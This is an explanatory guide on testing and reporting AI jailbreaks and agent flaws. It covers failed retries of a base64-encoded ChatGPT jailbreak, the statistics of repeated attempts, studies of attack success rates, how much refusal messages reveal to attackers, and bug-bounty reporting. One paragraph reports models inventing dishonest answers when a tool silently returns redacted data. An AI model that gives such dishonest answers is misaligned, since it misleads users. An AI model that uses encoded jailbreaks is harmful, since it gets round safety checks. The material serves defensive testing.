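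The failed attempts show only that this form of the trick no longer worked for SecurityWeek at the time. A fix is a reasonable explanation, especially so soon after a disclosure. But OpenAI might have blocked only Figueroa's wording, or changed the model for another reason. SecurityWeek may also have been unlucky, and it doesn't say how many times it tried.

The result does not show that OpenAI had blocked the whole class of encoded requests. Showing that would take repeated tests with several encodings, or an explanation from OpenAI of what it had changed. The failed attempts are also not evidence that Figueroa was wrong.

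Figueroa added that ChatGPT had tried to run the code "against itself". A tool-call record would show whether any code ran. Even if it did, running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox is an intended feature under OpenAI's rules for security reports. Anyone who claims to have escaped the sandbox has to include system information that shows where the code ran.

### What 20 failures can rule out

A model's answers vary by chance, so a trick that fails once may work on the next attempt. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance is 5%:

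(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If all 20 attempts fail, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as about 14%. For a different number of attempts, that number replaces the 20 in the formula.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this variation by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, with different random settings. The verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. The changes were concentrated in unclear cases. In one analysis, most copyright-related requests got unstable verdicts, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. An average over many requests can therefore hide a few that often succeed. The models were much smaller than those in leading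 coding assistants, so the percentages may not apply to those assistants.

The limit of 14% also applies only to the exact test setup. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, tested seven small open models with 520 harmful requests and varied the text around the requests. When they left out one fixed instruction about the form of the reply, the success rate of base64 requests fell from 96% to zero against one model and from 85% to zero against another.

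Those zeros may not mean that the models refused. The study scored how harmful the answers were, so a model that failed to decode the request and wrote nonsense would also have counted as safe. Base64 raised the attacker's success rate against one model from 23% to 85% but lowered it against another from 20% to 12%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) warns that researchers often compare success rates that measure different things. One team may measure how often a single attempt works, while another counts a request as successful if any of 50 attempts works. A trick with a 1% chance per attempt would score 1% by the first method and about 39% by the second. Testers should therefore report the success rate with the number of attempts, the settings and their definition of success.

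### How much should a refusal explain?

A clear refusal helps an honest user decide whether to correct a mistyped path, ask for access to a folder, or try again later because a filter was unavailable. It also shows a tester which check to examine. But an attacker can use the same information to adjust the next attempt, particularly if the message includes a filter's score or the passage that triggered it.

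The path check's refusal message can be fairly open. "This path is outside the workspace" reveals little, because the limit is not a secret. The message should be the same whether or not the outside file exists, or someone could use the difference to find out which files are on a company's server.

A refusal from a trained filter should give less detail, since the filter's boundary is less exact and an attacker can search for gaps. The message could state that a safety filter stopped the request and include a reference number, with the detailed reason logged for administrators. Cowork's exported log already includes the classifier's verdict and category. A vague message only slows an attacker down, though, because every refusal still shows that the attempt failed.

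The harness should also return an explicit error when a read fails. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the model never gave a dishonest answer under the deployment prompt when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned a redacted value, 45.3% of the answers were dishonest. The agents tested by Kaynar and colleagues still invented some answers after an explicit error, but they had more tools and could build a wrong answer from other data. Having the model state whether the retrieval succeeded before it answered also reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% in the study by Sethi and colleagues.

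### Reporting a result

OpenAI's security programme accepts reports of ordinary software flaws but excludes jailbreaks and invented output, including responses that only appear to reveal secrets or run code. A plausible password file with no other evidence would therefore not qualify as a security report. Testers can report jailbreaks and invented output through a separate form.

In March, OpenAI (2026) added a safety programme that covers text from outsiders that takes control of a user's agent. To qualify, the attack has to work at least half the time. OpenAI does not say in its announcement how many attempts to make, but 15 successes in 20 would be good evidence, since an attack that really works half the time does that well only about 2% of the time. An attack that works one time in ten would not qualify, even though it could harm many users if it were in a popular repository.

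0DIN accepts reports about several coding assistants, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro and Antigravity. It pays up to $7,500 for unauthorised changes to data and up to $15,000 for unauthorised execution of commands.

A useful report names the product, its version, the model and the relevant permission settings. It states which limit the assistant should have enforced and gives the steps to reproduce the result with a planted file. It includes the tool-call record, with private data removed, and the number of attempts, including failed ones. It also separates what the log shows from guesses about the cause.

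The recipient of a report can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real fault as invented. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes telling OpenAI that ChatGPT had displayed what looked like another person's medical information. The report was first closed as "not reproducible". After a wider internal review, OpenAI confirmed a technical fault that occurred only in narrow conditions, fixed it and paid $2,000. It did not confirm that the information was real or belonged to another user.

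Uzonyi recommends that companies check such reports against their own records before closing them. This seems right, because an outsider cannot check those records. An outsider who wants to test whether data leaks between users can plant a random value in a second account of their own. If somebody else's data appears, OpenAI's rules require the tester to stop, report it immediately and delete every copy.
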